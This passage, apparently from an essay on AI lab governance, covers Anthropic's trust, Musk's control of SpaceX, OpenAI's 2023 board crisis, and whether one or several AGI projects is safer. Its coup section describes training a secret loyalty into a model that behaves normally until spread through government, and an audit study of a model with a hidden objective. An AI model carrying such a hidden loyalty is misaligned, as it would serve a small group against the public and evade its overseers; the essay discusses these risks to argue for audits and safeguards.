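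Whoever holds that fourth seat could decide a close vote. The seat was empty in early October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board, and the chief executive broke ties at that time. If that rule survived the listing and a committee kept rejecting the trust's candidates, the board could split three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would break the tie.

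Outsiders had long doubted the trust's strength. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust, had explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. McQue reports that dissolving the trust now requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, so any one founder can block it.

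Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told McQue that founders and employees could still "ally against" the trustees in a fight over delaying a model. The employees would have money at stake. McQue puts their combined holdings at about $232 billion, or an average of almost $44 million for each of the 5,300 staff. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely with employees' support. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair runs a global health organisation, and the other trustees are a former head of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist.

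Control of SpaceX is much simpler. Musk had about 85% of the votes before the company's share sale, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Wang and Binnie (2026) found in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that only holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and Musk owned about 94% of that class.

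Shareholders who object will also find it hard to sue, because Texas law blocks lawsuits from holders of less than 3% of the stock. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was aiming for, shareholders would together need about $52 billion of shares to sue. In 2025 Musk said he wanted enough control of Tesla to steer it, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, he has enough control that other shareholders can't remove him.

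Alphabet's founders also have shares with extra votes. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept slightly more than half of the votes between them, according to recent filings. Page, whose views on AI alarmed Musk, could therefore still replace the people who run Google if Brin agreed. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu have never had comparable power.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's status as public benefit corporations could matter if serving the public interest became expensive. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had little choice but to accept Musk's high offer, even if they thought he would run the site badly. A benefit corporation's directors could have considered how he would run it. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding, not the public,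 can sue if directors ignore the public interest, and those shareholders would profit from the neglect.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board tested whether directors with no financial stake could restrain a chief executive. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company, and most of its six members held no shares. On 17 November, Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman, who lost his post as chairman, resigned the same day.

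Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on its board, and learned of the decision to remove Altman only shortly before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed.

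The directors also asked Anthropic about a merger, which would have put two of the leading laboratories under one management. Amodei declined. By 22 November, Altman had agreed to return as chief executive with a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and used it, but they couldn't keep the company together without him. Nine in ten employees threatened to leave, and the threat was believable because they had a rival employer to go to. OpenAI could have survived losing a few researchers, but hardly that many employees at once.

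Whether the board lost a fight about safety is less clear. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Toner said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The directors never gave staff a detailed explanation during the crisis, and a board that could name a specific danger might have kept more support. The episode is still strong evidence that a board's formal powers can fail when employees, investors and a large partner all want the chief executive back.

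Anthropic's trust has the same weakness in a milder form. It can change directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it can't dismiss Amodei directly. If the directors dismissed him, employees could threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's employees did with Altman.

### How rivals limit each other's power

The same freedom to leave can protect people from a bad leader. Anthropic's founders could leave OpenAI and keep working on frontier models, and researchers who distrust one chief executive can take what they know to another laboratory. If there were only one laboratory, they would have to stay or give up the work.

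Having more laboratories also gives customers and governments alternatives. No company can demand control over how a government behaves in exchange for its model, because the government can buy from another company. When Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude in early 2026, OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Competition limited Anthropic's power in that dispute, but it also weakened Anthropic's attempt to limit the government's power. Whether this counts as spreading power depends on whether one fears the company or the government more.

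Altman says he wants to spread control beyond the laboratories. When OpenAI confidentially filed for a share sale in June, he described a "broad distribution of power" and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. People with their own capable AI would be harder to cheat or bully, but OpenAI could still withdraw their access.

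### Why the number of laboratories can mislead

Very few newcomers can afford to build frontier models. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A founder who distrusts today's leaders can still start a laboratory, as Musk did in 2023, but needs money on a scale that only the largest companies, governments and stock markets can provide.

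Those backers may end up as owners. DeepMind sold itself to Google even though AGI research was much cheaper then, and OpenAI turned to Microsoft because donors could not pay for its computers. xAI became part of SpaceX, whose satellite internet business made $4.42 billion in operating profit in 2025, while the combined company spent $12.7 billion on equipment for AI, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. The merger put a frontier laboratory, a social network, a rocket company and a satellite network in one company under Musk's voting control, though he already controlled xAI.

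A laboratory that needs money doesn't always have to give up control. Anthropic is the best example, because it sold shares to thousands of investors while giving them almost no control. OpenAI may do the same, and Khaleej Times mentions reports of a listing in 2027. But both companies had become leaders before public investors would accept such terms. A laboratory that had fallen behind would probably have to give investors more control.

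The laboratories also have investors in common. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, even though Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. A stake in a rival gives an investor some reason to want that rival to succeed, but it is weaker evidence of control, since Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold stock that has no votes except where the law requires them.

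### How a small group could seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how control of a laboratory could turn into control of a country. People who seize power have always needed many others to obey them. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group may no longer need anyone else's cooperation to seize power.

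Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace people, for example in the army, with AI systems that obey only him. A laboratory's chief executive, or a few of its engineers, could train a secret loyalty into a model that behaves normally until it has spread through the government. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone trying to stop the group.

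If a company uses a model with a secret loyalty to help train its next model, the loyalty could carry over without anyone repeating the original crime. AI that does research also removes the check that OpenAI's employees used in 2023, because a chief executive whose AI systems can do the work would lose little if 700 people left. That could help a responsible board survive a staff revolt, but it would help a reckless leader just as much.

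Having several laboratories protects against one group having exclusive access to the best systems. It also helps against secret loyalties if the government buys from more than one supplier, because a hidden instruction in one company's model won't control the other companies' models. It does much less against a head of state who can order all the companies to supply obedient systems, which may be possible when they are all under the same government.

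### One Western project or several

Some people would replace the American laboratories with a single national project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

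Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* and tentatively concluded that merging the laboratories would be a mistake. They compare the options on three main points:

- **Racing.** A single project would end the race between Western laboratories. It could also alarm China and intensify the race between countries, so they consider the overall effect unclear.
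- **Security.** A government could protect one project better than companies protect several. But the project would also be a more valuable target, and China might try harder to steal from it.
- **Power.** A single project would remove the rival laboratories that might otherwise detect or resist an abuse. They think this clearly counts against merging, and it largely decides their conclusion.

They are much less certain about how many projects there should be than about the need for safeguards in either case. A well-run single project could be better than a reckless contest between five companies, but they argue that nobody can count on a single project being well run, and that a merger would be hard to undo.

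Defenders of a single project can reply that secret corporate plans threaten democracy more than an agency accountable to elected politicians does. That is a good reason to prefer public control if the legislature and courts can supervise the project, but a much weaker one if the project is so secret that only the president and a few officials know what its systems can do.

Later work has added to the international objection. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states would not accept a Manhattan Project for AI and might sabotage it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that winning such a race could also endanger the winner's democracy, because the technology would give a few people so much power.

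A project run by several countries might avoid some of this. Forethought, the research group that published Hadshar and Davidson's essay, suggested in 2025 that the West could copy Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Members' votes depended on how much they invested in the system and used it, so the United States could lead without complete control. This model would give the leading country more power than Hassabis's CERN-like project would, which makes it easier for America to accept but less reassuring to everyone else. Intelsat is also an imperfect precedent because satellites never threatened to make one member stronger than all the others combined.

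Governments could also add a public laboratory without closing the private ones, which helped in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The public laboratory would need enough computing power to make a difference.

### The same lead buys safety and power

Having fewer laboratories may weaken the race, but it increases the harm if the people running the remaining ones are untrustworthy. The size of that increase depends on how well rivals can stop one another.

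Suppose each laboratory's leaders have a chance p of trying to seize power, and each attempt has a chance q of succeeding. If there are n laboratories of equal strength, and their leaders act independently,

chance of a takeover = 1 − (1 − p × q)ⁿ.

If each laboratory has a 10% chance (p) of trying to seize control, a single laboratory that nobody can stop poses a 10% risk. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one tries rises to 41%, but if rivals stop nine in ten attempts, the chance that one succeeds is only about 5%. Five laboratories are safer than one if rivals stop more than roughly four in five attempts.

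Including the risk of accidents can reverse the answer. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which the chance of a catastrophic accident is 10% with one project and 20% with five racing laboratories, and rivals still stop nine takeovers in ten.

| Chance that a laboratory's leaders would try to seize power | Accident or takeover with one project | Accident or takeover with five laboratories |
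|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 24% |
| 25% | 33% | 30% |

All the figures in the table are invented. One project is safer in the first row and five laboratories are safer in the second, although the rows differ only in how far the leaders can be trusted. Someone who thinks human extinction is much worse than dictatorship should give accidents more weight than the table does. That favours a single project, unless its leaders would be careless as well as ambitious.

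The calculation assumes that the laboratories are equally strong. If one is far ahead, the others can't stop it, and they intensify the race without protecting anyone. This makes the trade-off harder to avoid. Hassabis wanted a lead because it would give a careful laboratory time for safety work, but the same lead could let an untrustworthy laboratory overpower everyone else, as Musk feared.

### Outside audit and shared oversight

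Common rules, such as those Hassabis and Amodei propose, might slow the laboratories without giving any of them a decisive lead, so several companies would remain to restrain one another.

Most of their proposals focus on dangerous models. To guard against dangerous leaders, auditors would also have to check whom a model obeys and how executives use it before its release. Davidson and colleagues recommend tests for secret loyalties and rules that forbid models from helping with a coup. They also want companies to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access.

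*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) suggests that such tests can work if auditors have enough access. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth failed, having only been able to send the model questions and read its answers. The aim was fairly harmless, and a chief executive who gave a model a real hidden aim would try harder to conceal it. Still, the result is a good reason to insist on access to the model's inner workings and training data.

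Auditors also need someone to report to. Auditors who report only to the chief executive can't restrain him. If they report to the board instead, it may learn of a problem and still be unable to act on it, as OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests. A regulator with the power to stop a model would be stronger, but whoever controlled the regulator would have power over every laboratory.

The American government may also become a part-owner of a laboratory. In June 2026 OpenAI was discussing a government stake with the Trump administration, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. A government that owned part of one laboratory would profit from treating that laboratory's rivals more harshly, and a president could influence both the company and its inspectors. Auditors would be harder to capture if they also reported to Congress and the courts and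 no single official could dismiss them.
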